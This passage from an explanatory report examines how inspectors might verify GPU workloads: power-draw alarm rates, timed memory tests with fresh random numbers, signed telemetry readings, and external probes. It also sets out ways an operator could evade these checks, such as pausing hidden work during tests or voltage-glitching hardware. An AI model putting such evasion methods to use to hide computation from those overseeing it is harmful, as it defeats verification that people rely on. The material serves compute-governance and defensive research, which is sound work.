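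The detector raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 10,000 idle GPUs would raise about 1,200 alarms an hour. It raised none during decode, but Kimpson had only 28 minutes of decode data from the test day, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about six alarms an hour per GPU.

The study used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in earlier examples. A company that serves several models to thousands of users would have to record each model under varied load. Kimpson did not measure how the reference would grow.

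An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary computing tasks that the operator had not declared. It also flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations of training and then discarded the results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent cause.

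Kimpson cites a companion study he wrote with Baker and Graham. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* estimates the maximum amount of hidden work but does not identify its kind. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can run the declared work again. For example, suppose a GPU draws 600 W and the declared job could plausibly need anything between 300 and 600 W. Up to 300 W could then be hidden work. If the same job draws 580 W when the inspector repeats it, only about 20 W remain unexplained.

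Estimating the amount of inference from watts is harder because the energy per token depends heavily on batching. An operator who adds forbidden requests to a permitted model's batches could generate many tokens within those 20 W.

### Timed tests of an untrusted machine

An inspector who trusts none of the readings can give the GPU a task and time the answer. The task must include a fresh random number so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. The inspector can then detect a hidden program because it slows the GPU or takes up its memory. If the task takes three seconds on an idle GPU, a hidden program that uses a quarter of the GPU's time makes it take four.

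In a memory test, the GPU fills its memory with data based on the random number and then reads all of it repeatedly. An H100 can read 80 GB in about 24 milliseconds. If a hidden model occupies 16 GB, then 16 GB of the test data has to stay in the server's main memory and cross the PCIe link on each pass, which takes at least 250 milliseconds. A hundred passes would take at least 25 seconds instead of 2.4, a difference too large to come from ordinary network delays.

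The operator can pass both tests by pausing the hidden work. Weights don't change during inference, so the operator doesn't have to save them before the test data overwrites them. The GPU can load them again afterwards in about a quarter of a second. The tests only catch hidden work that continues while they run, so they are more likely to catch an intruder who doesn't know about them than an operator who does.

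A full memory test also interrupts permitted work, because it displaces the approved model along with any hidden one, and users lose the stored results of their unfinished conversations. The inspector could cause less disruption by testing only the memory that should be free, but a program such as vLLM may leave very little free. The inspector would also have to make sure that the answer came from the right GPU and not from an idle one nearby.

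### Signed readings and what they cost

Signed readings would protect the whole path from the GPU to the dashboard. The GPU would hold a secret key that no software on the server could read, and it would sign each reading with that key. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the reading came from that GPU and that nobody had altered it. If each signature also covered the time and a random number from the inspector, the operator could not replay old readings.

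SANSAR's altered library could not have produced valid signatures for its random temperatures. The intruders could still have blocked the real readings, so a missing signature would have to raise an alert. Signing would add little data. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, so 10,000 GPUs each signing one reading a second would add 640 kilobytes a second.

The hard part is protecting the key and the sensor from someone with physical access to the GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp recommend research into tamper-resistant ways of reading and signing telemetry, but did not build one. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher disturbed the power supply of an older NVIDIA chip during startup to change settings that the company had designed to be permanent. The attack did not extract a signing key, but it suggests that an owner with time and equipment may defeat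 protections that stop a remote intruder.

An external probe needs no secret inside the GPU, but the inspector has to protect the probe and its cables, probably with someone on site. Recording ten million samples a second at two bytes each produces about 1.7 terabytes a day for each GPU. Recording 38,000 samples a second, a rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well, produces 6.6 gigabytes a day. The equipment could also calculate the classifier's features as it records and keep only those.

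A company that wants to catch intruders or employees has an easier task than a treaty inspector because it controls the building. It can collect readings from server management chips and rack meters on a network that the GPU servers cannot reach, without buying a probe for every GPU. Those meters would not help an inspector, because the owner controls them.

Neither signatures nor probes can show whether the work was permitted. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload, which would make any undeclared work a breach. Even then, if an operator declared a chatbot and let forbidden customers use it, the electrical current would match the declared pattern and the signatures would be genuine.
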